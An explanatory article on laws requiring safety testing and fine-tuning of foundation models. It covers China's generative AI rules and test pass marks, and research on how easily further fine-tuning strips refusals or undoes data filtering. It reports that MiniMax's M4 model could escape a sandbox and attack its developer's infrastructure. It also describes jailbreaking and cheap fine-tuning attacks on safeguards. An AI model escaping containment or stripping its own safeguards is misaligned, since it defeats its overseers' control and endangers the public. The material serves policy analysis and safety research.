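# Mandatory Safety Testing and Fine-Tuning Requirements for Foundation Models

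## What a testing or fine-tuning requirement asks of a developer

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. Under a safety testing requirement, the company that makes such a model must by law test it for dangers, usually before release. Under a fine-tuning requirement, the company must train the model further so that it behaves safely. China, the European Union and three US states have passed laws in this area. The US Congress is considering several bills as of December 2026, and the British government tests models by agreement with their makers.

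Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable foundation models of their time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for regulating them on two assumptions. It assumes that the models pose significant risks, for instance by telling people how to acquire biological weapons. It also assumes that companies will not reduce those risks enough on their own, because the market pushes them to underinvest in safety.

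### From raw data to release

Developers build foundation models in stages that overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes data collection as the first stage. Staff gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material, which can include passages with dangerous knowledge.

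Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of nodes, and the strength of each connection between them is called a weight. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained on which requests to refuse.

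That training happens in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or feedback. Safety fine-tuning is the part meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Developers commonly do it in two ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example requests together with the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give answers of that sort.
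- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to a request and people choose the better one. These choices usually train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The developer then adjusts the original model towards answers that score highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). For example, if a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the refusal is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then use these scores to train the original model, usually subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because without it the model tends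 to produce strange outputs that score well but are useless. Some developers use feedback from another AI model in place of human feedback.

Safety fine-tuning changes how a model tends to respond but does not reliably remove what it learned in pretraining, so researchers ask how long the change lasts.

Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specifications. Some tests examine safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from causing harm. In red-teaming, for example, testers play the attacker and try to get past the model's refusals. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm at all, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, so they try different prompts, fine-tune it further, or give it a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools or memory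 or lets it work in several steps. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described this testing as more art than science.

Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, often with filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and releases it. If it offers the model as a service, through a website or a programming interface, the weights stay on its machines and the developer can correct the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which makes safeguards much easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

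### Where a law can intervene

A law can apply at any of these stages, including before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes regimes in which companies notify the government of any planned training run that exceeds a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Belfield took 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold in 2024 and estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Lawmakers use computation as a rough stand-in for danger because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

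A law could require developers to filter training data and to fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests. Testing duties fit best just before release, when the model is complete and the developer still controls every copy. For open-weight models, this is the last chance to prevent a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers of these models need to run additional tests, because bad actors can fine-tune the models to remove their protections. After release, a law can also require developers to monitor use and correct faults.

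Safeguards at one stage of a model's development or use may not protect the others. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found developers combining safeguards during training and deployment with later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

### Process, result and technique

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, has trained a foundation model that can answer many chemistry questions. Lawmakers want to stop the model from helping anyone make a nerve agent. They could write Tarn's legal duty in three ways.

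Under a **process duty**, Tarn must test whether the model gives usable help with nerve agents and report the results to a regulator before release. If Tarn puts 200 such requests to the model, gets usable help with 30 of them, and reports this, it has complied. The law must either settle separately whether Tarn may release the model or leave that decision to Tarn.

Under a **result duty**, the model must refuse requests for help with nerve agents. Because the model failed 30 times out of 200, Tarn would break the law by releasing it. Tarn can fix the problem by any method, such as fine-tuning the model, adding a filter, or removing the relevant chemistry from the training data and retraining. The duty is hard to word, because perfect refusal against determined users is probably out of reach, so somebody has to set a pass mark and write the list of requests. A model that refused every question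 about pesticides would pass easily but be useless to a toxicologist. The law also has to say whether the duty applies to the model or to the whole product. If Tarn relies on a filter, its online service may pass while a downloadable copy of the same model fails, because the filter is not part of the weights.

**A technique duty** requires Tarn to fine-tune the model with RLHF to refuse such requests. An inspector can check this from the training records. But Tarn complies by doing the training, even if the model still helps with 30 of 200 requests afterwards.

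Technique duties go out of date as techniques improve. Schuett and colleagues give "Models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback" as an example of a very specific rule, but their chapter also gives a reason not to adopt it. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on this technique, but by 2024 newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. Fine-tuning may also be the wrong stage to regulate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against later malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. To prevent misuse, Schuett and colleagues would have standards bodies set objectives such as a given level of resistance to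 jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), which is a result duty.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) support process duties in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and favour management-based regulation, a flexible approach that makes a company responsible for managing its own risks and keeps humans in charge of oversight. According to the summary in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they favour this approach because AI is too varied for prescriptive rules.

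*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, shows what such duties might include. Developers who follow it set limits on the risk they will tolerate, use red teams, and reassess the risks each time they decide whether to proceed with a major stage. They also record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. A regulator could check nearly all of this on paper, but as Tarn's case shows, a company can follow the process faithfully and still have a model that explains nerve agents.

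### Specific rules or broad principles

Rule-makers also choose how precisely to write a duty. "Test the model by adequate methods" and "put these 200 requests to the model under this protocol" are both process duties, but they would feel very different to Tarn. Schuett and colleagues compare the choice to traffic law, which can tell drivers to keep to a reasonable speed or set a limit of 70 miles per hour.

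An advantage of specific rules is that companies know in advance what the law requires and inspectors can check compliance cheaply. Companies with poor incentives also have less room to interpret their duties in their own favour. But lawmakers can only write a good rule if they already know which behaviour reduces the risk. Rules for a fast-moving technology also need frequent revision, and they encourage companies to comply superficially or exploit loopholes. The chapter cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example.

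Lawmakers can adopt a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", before anyone has settled on the best way to achieve it. Such a principle makes companies, which have most of the expertise, responsible for finding a method and rewards them for inventing better ones. It also creates uncertainty for the companies, makes enforcement more expensive and risks arbitrary decisions by the regulator.

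Schuett and colleagues favor principles for now, with close supervision, and expect the law to become more specific as good practice emerges. They think duties to report information can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know, but testing duties should stay abstract, even in voluntary standards. In a survey the chapter cites of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, but there was no settled practice for doing so.

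The recommendation depends heavily on the regulators. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and they concede that this could support either approach, since a company that can't be trusted with a principle may also game a rule. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise, but argue that judging a company's safety work is much easier than prescribing it, and that regulators can call in independent experts. That seems right for a well-documented test. It is less obvious when the regulator has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, because companies understand that part of testing best.

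From the 1990s onwards, American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The chapter points out that this precedent has limited force because nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did.

### Four degrees of force

Laws also differ in how much discretion they give the company when a test goes badly. The table shows how four levels of strictness would apply to Tarn.

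| Degree of force | What Tarn must do | If the model helps with 30 requests out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Disclose its safety policy and what testing it does | The public may find out; Tarn decides whether to release |
| Test | Run tests for nerve-agent help and report the results | The regulator finds out; Tarn decides whether to release |
| Meet a standard | Keep failures below a set limit | Tarn breaks the law if it releases the model |
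| Obtain approval | Wait for an authority's permission | Tarn cannot lawfully release until the authority agrees |

For the first three, enforcement mostly comes afterwards, through fines, lawsuits or an order to take the model off the market. An approval regime, also called licensing, works in advance, so it can prevent harm that no fine would repair. But it delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and its effectiveness depends on the authority's judgement. A lax approval regime could well restrain Tarn less than a strict standard with heavy fines.

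Belfield expects governments to move up this scale gradually. Companies would first share the results of their own tests, then independent bodies would test as well, and eventually regulators may decide whether a high-risk model can go into use. Before training, developers could similarly have to give notice of a training run, then submit a risk assessment, and later obtain permission, as is required for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches.

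### Who checks

Every degree of force needs somebody to establish the facts, and there are three candidates.

The developer knows its model best. Schuett and colleagues note that its staff know which techniques bring out the model's abilities, and that these techniques can differ a good deal between models. But the developer also has the most to gain from a reassuring result.

A private auditor is somewhat independent of the company. Its independence depends on who chooses and pays it, and on how much of the model the company lets it see. Under some proposals, the government would formally recognise such auditors as independent verification organisations.

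The state has no product to sell and can compel developers to answer its questions if the legislature grants it the power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the technical staff to test models and does so by agreement with their developers. Belfield thinks state testers will also need controlled access to the model and perhaps to the weights themselves, which developers guard closely. Schuett and colleagues even suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

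These checks can be combined. In Tarn's case, the company might run the 200 requests, an auditor might repeat a sample of them in its own words, and a regulator might read both reports.

### From a failed test to more fine-tuning

Belfield proposes that if the tests do not show a model to be acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, more safeguards around the model, or further fine-tuning on different data. Developers already test and fine-tune their models repeatedly, and the proposal would let a regulator require them to do so. Tarn, for example, would fine-tune its model on more examples of refused nerve-agent requests and then submit it for testing again.

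The second test would have to use requests Tarn had not seen. Otherwise the company could train the model to refuse those 200 sentences and little else. The regulator would also want to check that the extra training had not damaged the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Under this arrangement, the statute requires a test and doesn't need to mention fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is one remedy an official can choose after seeing a particular model's results. Most existing laws are even looser. They require developers to assess and reduce risks, or to disclose how they do so, but let them choose the technique. The clearest exception is China, whose rules name retraining as a remedy when a model has produced illegal content.

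## China's rules on retraining and security assessment

China's rules apply to AI services offered to the public rather than to models themselves. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023 and is still in force. Both versions name further training as a way to correct a model that has produced forbidden content, but the draft was much stricter about it.

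### The three-month deadline

Article 15 of the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), applied whenever a company or its users found output that broke the measures. The company had to filter such content and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again "through such methods as optimization training". Optimization training comes after pretraining, so the term corresponds roughly to fine-tuning.

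This duty required a particular result and suggested a technique for achieving it. It was also very broad. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", so an ordinary factual mistake could have triggered the three-month deadline.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) expected companies to struggle with Article 15, because it is hard to trace the source of a forbidden answer and to retrain a model so that it never gives that answer again. The newsletter ChinaTalk viewed the three-month deadline more favourably, as a grace period after a first offence. Both readings fit the text. Three months is probably plenty for a round of fine-tuning, but extra time does not help if nobody knows how to guarantee the result.

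Article 14 of the final text covers this. It requires companies to "employ measures such as model optimization training to make corrections", in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The table compares the two versions.

| | Draft of April 2023 | In force since August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Any output that breaks the measures | Illegal content |
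| What the company must do | Filter the content and prevent the model from repeating it | Stop and remove the content, make corrections, report to the authorities |
| Deadline for retraining | Three months | None |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, correction orders, suspension or termination of the service, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |

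The final version is easier to comply with than the draft, but harder to enforce. Under the draft, an official could have checked compliance by asking the model the same question three months later and seeing whether it gave the same answer. Under Article 14, the official has to judge whether the company's corrections were good enough. Training is still the only correction method the article names, but it is given as an example, so a company could presumably install a better filter instead.

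Sun and Zeng compare the draft and final texts article by article in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and find a wider shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. For example, the draft required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. They think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime influenced the changes. Han Kun (2023), in a second note that covers the final text, also credits industry feedback, along with the regulators' fuller consideration of technical limits.

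### What a company does before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The requirement does not depend on the amount of computation used in training. A small model behind a public chatbot must go through the procedure, but a far more capable model that a company uses only internally does not, because Article 2 exempts organisations that do not offer a service to the mainland public.

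The details of the assessment come from a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "security assessment" and "safety assessment" are the same thing.) The CAC describes the filing route in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of filed services. Together they give this sequence:

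1. The company tests its model and training data and reviews its procedures. It can hire an outside agency for this but does not have to.
2. It writes a report that marks each provision of the technical document as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If the company did the assessment itself, the legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all sign.
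3. It files through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC completes the filing.
4. Once the service is public, the company displays the model's name and filing number.

TC260-003 bars companies from building services on another firm's foundation model unless that model is on file. A company that builds an application on another firm's filed model follows a shorter process and registers with the local office.

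The Interim Measures use the term "filing" rather than "licensing", but the procedure works much like an approval regime. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had "received approval" to offer their services to the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. Under TC260-003, a company that fails an item can still apply by reporting the failure with a plan for fixing it, though the document leaves open whether the CAC will accept that. Officials can also investigate beyond the report, since Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires companies to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help.

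### Question banks and pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The two documents list the same 31 risks and set the same main figures. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the national standard, so some of its drafters are also tested under it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) contains the full text in English.

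| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions graded by people, and 1,000 graded by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Refusal of harmful questions | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of harmless questions | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

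A model can therefore give up to 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. It can answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer. Companies write the questions and should update their question banks at least once a month, although only the 2025 text sets a monthly schedule for the questions a model should answer.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. Tarn, the fictional company with the nerve-agent problem, therefore could not raise its score with an output filter and would have to change the model.

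The limit on how often a model may refuse harmless questions is unusual, and it stops companies from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The harmless questions must at least cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever Chinese history comes up would fail. But the list does not include chemistry, so a model that refuses every question about pesticides could probably still pass.

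TC260-003 recommends sizes for the question banks but requires the sample sizes and pass marks. The national standard is only recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, and the 90% mark is the only one of these figures in its main text. The figures for the question banks, the samples and the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The main text keeps the underlying rule that a model must refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, and must answer everything else. Companies still have good reason to meet the figures, because the standard is meant to support filing.

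A bigger weakness is that the 90% pass mark is an average across all 31 risks, so a model can meet it while failing completely on one kind of harm. Suppose Tarn puts its nerve-agent questions under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another". The standard requires only 20 questions on that risk, out of 2,000. About ten of them would appear in a random sample of 1,000, so a model that helped with every one would lose about one percentage point.

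### Fine-tuning in the standards

The technical documents set firmer requirements for training than Article 14 does. Under TC260-003, when monitoring reveals a safety problem in a running service, the company must improve the model "through targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". The 2025 standard adds "and other methods", which gives companies more choice of technique.

The 2025 standard also covers training before release. Companies must treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests two ways to improve it:

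- They can collect questions that lead the model into risky answers, use them to improve the model, and test it again.
- They can build a set of safety examples and fine-tune the model on it. One person labels each example, and somebody else has to approve it.

An assessor checks the training records for evidence of this work and for the test results that followed. But CSET's translation contains no requirement that companies keep the questions they train on separate from those that count towards the pass mark. Monthly updates to the question bank make it harder to train to the test only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

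A company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% of which must be clean. Software checks a sample of at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean. After an important update to the model, the company must repeat its safety assessment.

### Filings and enforcement

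The number of filings has grown quickly. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, and local offices had registered 435 applications. By 31 October 2026 the CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. That is 497 new filings in ten months, or about 50 a month. At that rate, officials probably rely heavily on the companies' own reports. The CAC's notice lists completed filings but not rejections, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how often models fail.

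In April 2026 the CAC started a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and its targets included unfiled models. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the results of the first phase in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. This figure covers missing filings, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, so readers cannot tell from it how many companies had skipped an assessment. In Zhejiang province, officials had companies make their systems better at judging meaning and also run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that old faults have not returned. This is close to Belfield's idea of a regulator that orders fixes after a bad result, although Xinhua does not mention retraining.

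Penalties for skipping the assessment look mild. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (新华网, 2026) lists ten enforcement cases that the CAC published in September 2026. A company in Jiangsu had run, without a security assessment, two websites that passed users' questions to several large models. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan had offered AI chat and image generation inside WeChat without proper labels or an assessment, and officials ordered the service offline. The list reports no fine in either case, although it includes fines for stolen data and for unlawfully collecting customers' facial data.

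The most critical official assessment comes from the Ministry of Public Security, whose cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect filed and registered models during 2026. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) published the bureau's conclusions in *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators focused their protections on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over how people used the output or where data went. It described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It also pointed out the weakness of process duties, finding that operators most often faked compliance by buying security equipment without using it or announcing policies without carrying them out.

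### Political content and other harms

Critics object that the system is mainly a tool of censorship. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, describes it as deeply tied to information control, in contrast to the security aims of US reviews. Much in the rules supports this view. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the standard's first group of risks consists of violations of those values. Each risk in that group needs at least 50 test questions, while leaking personal information needs only 20. In both September cases about missed assessments, the danger officials cited was to "content security".

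But the list of risks is broader than the objection suggests. Only three of the 31 are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The same group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information. Nine other risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to individuals, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In its note on the 2024 document, CSET similarly distinguishes risks that other countries widely recognise from those specific to China's censored internet. How much politics matters in practice depends on the questions companies write and on which wrong answers bother officials most.

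The requirements are weaker for the severe harms that worry people about frontier models. Under TC260-003, companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test questions, samples or pass marks for these risks. The 2025 standard drops the passage but adds a duty to check models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

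A fixed set of questions also cannot replace a dangerous-capability evaluation. A model with an advanced ability to attack computer networks could pass the Chinese test if it declined the harmful questions in the bank.

### New rules and frontier risks

Regulators have extended the system to new products. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. The draft named "negative sampling" and "adversarial training" as ways to make generated content safer, GMT8 Press (2025) reported. Negative sampling teaches a model from examples of what not to produce, and adversarial training uses inputs designed to make the model fail. The final rules took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly digest of the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). The digest also lists an announcement by China's planning agency that it would speed up work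 on a general AI law.

Work on technical tests also continues. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported a state-led benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised press reports of planned standards that would cover AI from development to use and address the possibility of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable.

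Some Chinese experts want to go further. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. The report, whose three leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, is not binding and does not represent any government's position.

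Courts may also put pressure on developers. In *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, Yablonskaya (2026) describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a generative AI provider is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A court might treat missing tests as a sign of fault, which would give companies a reason to go beyond the standard.

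The Chinese tests closest to dangerous-capability evaluations are currently the companies' own. In December 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported on M4, a new model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. MiniMax found that M4 could break published encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness, escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company restricted some of these abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. The week before, DeepSeek had published a policy that sets stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard requires tests like MiniMax's, and both companies remain free to change their policies.

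## Experiments on how long safety fine-tuning lasts

China's tests measure a model as its developer releases it, but other people often train the model further. Companies fine-tune it on their own documents to build products, and some people fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. A law that requires safety fine-tuning protects people from these later versions only if the model keeps refusing harmful requests after further training. Researchers have tested this since 2023 and found that the refusals usually don't last long.

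### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two well-known models. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private but let customers fine-tune it through a paid service, while Meta had published the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both companies had worked extensively on safety fine-tuning.

The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, before and after further training.

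| Further training on | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because the researchers used different standing instructions to the model with each dataset.

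Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples undid most of its safety training and cost less than $0.20. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had become willing to help with harmful requests in general.

The results for harmless data matter more for ordinary businesses. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and nobody would choose them to break a safeguard, but fine-tuning on them still weakened refusals in every case. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. The models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, so a retest that covered only a few kinds of harm could miss the damage.

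In a Stanford policy brief from January 2024, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues explained the findings to lawmakers. In their reading, fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and revealed bad behaviour already present in the models, rather than teaching them new bad behaviour. They gave the example of a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that the model has lost its safeguards. They wanted developers to warn customers about this and to share the tools for restoring the safeguards.

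### Safeguards built to resist further training

Both models are now long out of date, and researchers have since proposed dozens of safeguards meant to survive tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added a defence.

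The team tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because heavy retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but can no longer do much. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. All 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

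These 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and some were base models with little safety training to lose. But when base models were compared with their finished versions, training after pretraining seemed to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3, a Chinese model family. So lawmakers can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model harder to tamper with.

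Inventors of defences also tend to overrate them, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who reviewed this research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack such defences, even the best last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

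### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has less to reveal if somebody removes its refusals. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data and others on filtered versions. The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the more selective version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and those classified as harmless were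 put back into the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not drop. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning, which had weakened refusals in 2023, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the rival safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

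O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker than others of the same size and had no training as chatbots, and that the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to make a weapon. A filtered model could also use dangerous information if a user supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. They add that a person with such a paper could read it without the model, so the extra help might be small.

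Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise it. A developer can remove virology from the training data, but writing a scam email takes no rare knowledge that could be filtered out. Hacking is hard to filter because, as Casper and colleagues point out, attackers and defenders of computer systems use much of the same knowledge. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

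### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps isn't a lot. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training data. The research dataset and tests they used cost their makers more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

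In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 if a suitable dataset is already available. They also ran an experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins and are used by biologists to predict the effects of mutations. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of less than $80 even for the largest model.

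| What further training undid | Model | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 |
| Filtering of biology text (estimate by Maiwald and colleagues) | Language model, 6.9 billion weights | About $50 |
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Protein model, 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 |

The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ and the figures leave out the cost of data and expertise. Still, filtering raised the price by a factor of a few hundred, to less than $100. Finding data is also not an obstacle when the data is public, as most protein sequences are.

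These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so results at larger sizes matter a lot, and those so far are somewhat encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering removed more ability from larger models and was harder to reverse in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from language models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by deleting individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Undoing the filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading method of making a trained model "unlearn" a subject.

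Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining data before they recovered, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed relatively less. Different set-ups may explain part of this disagreement, since Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of pretraining data and Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither result shows how durable a filter would be in a frontier model hundreds of times larger. Filtering also does not always work in practice. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model.

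### Hosted models and open-weight models

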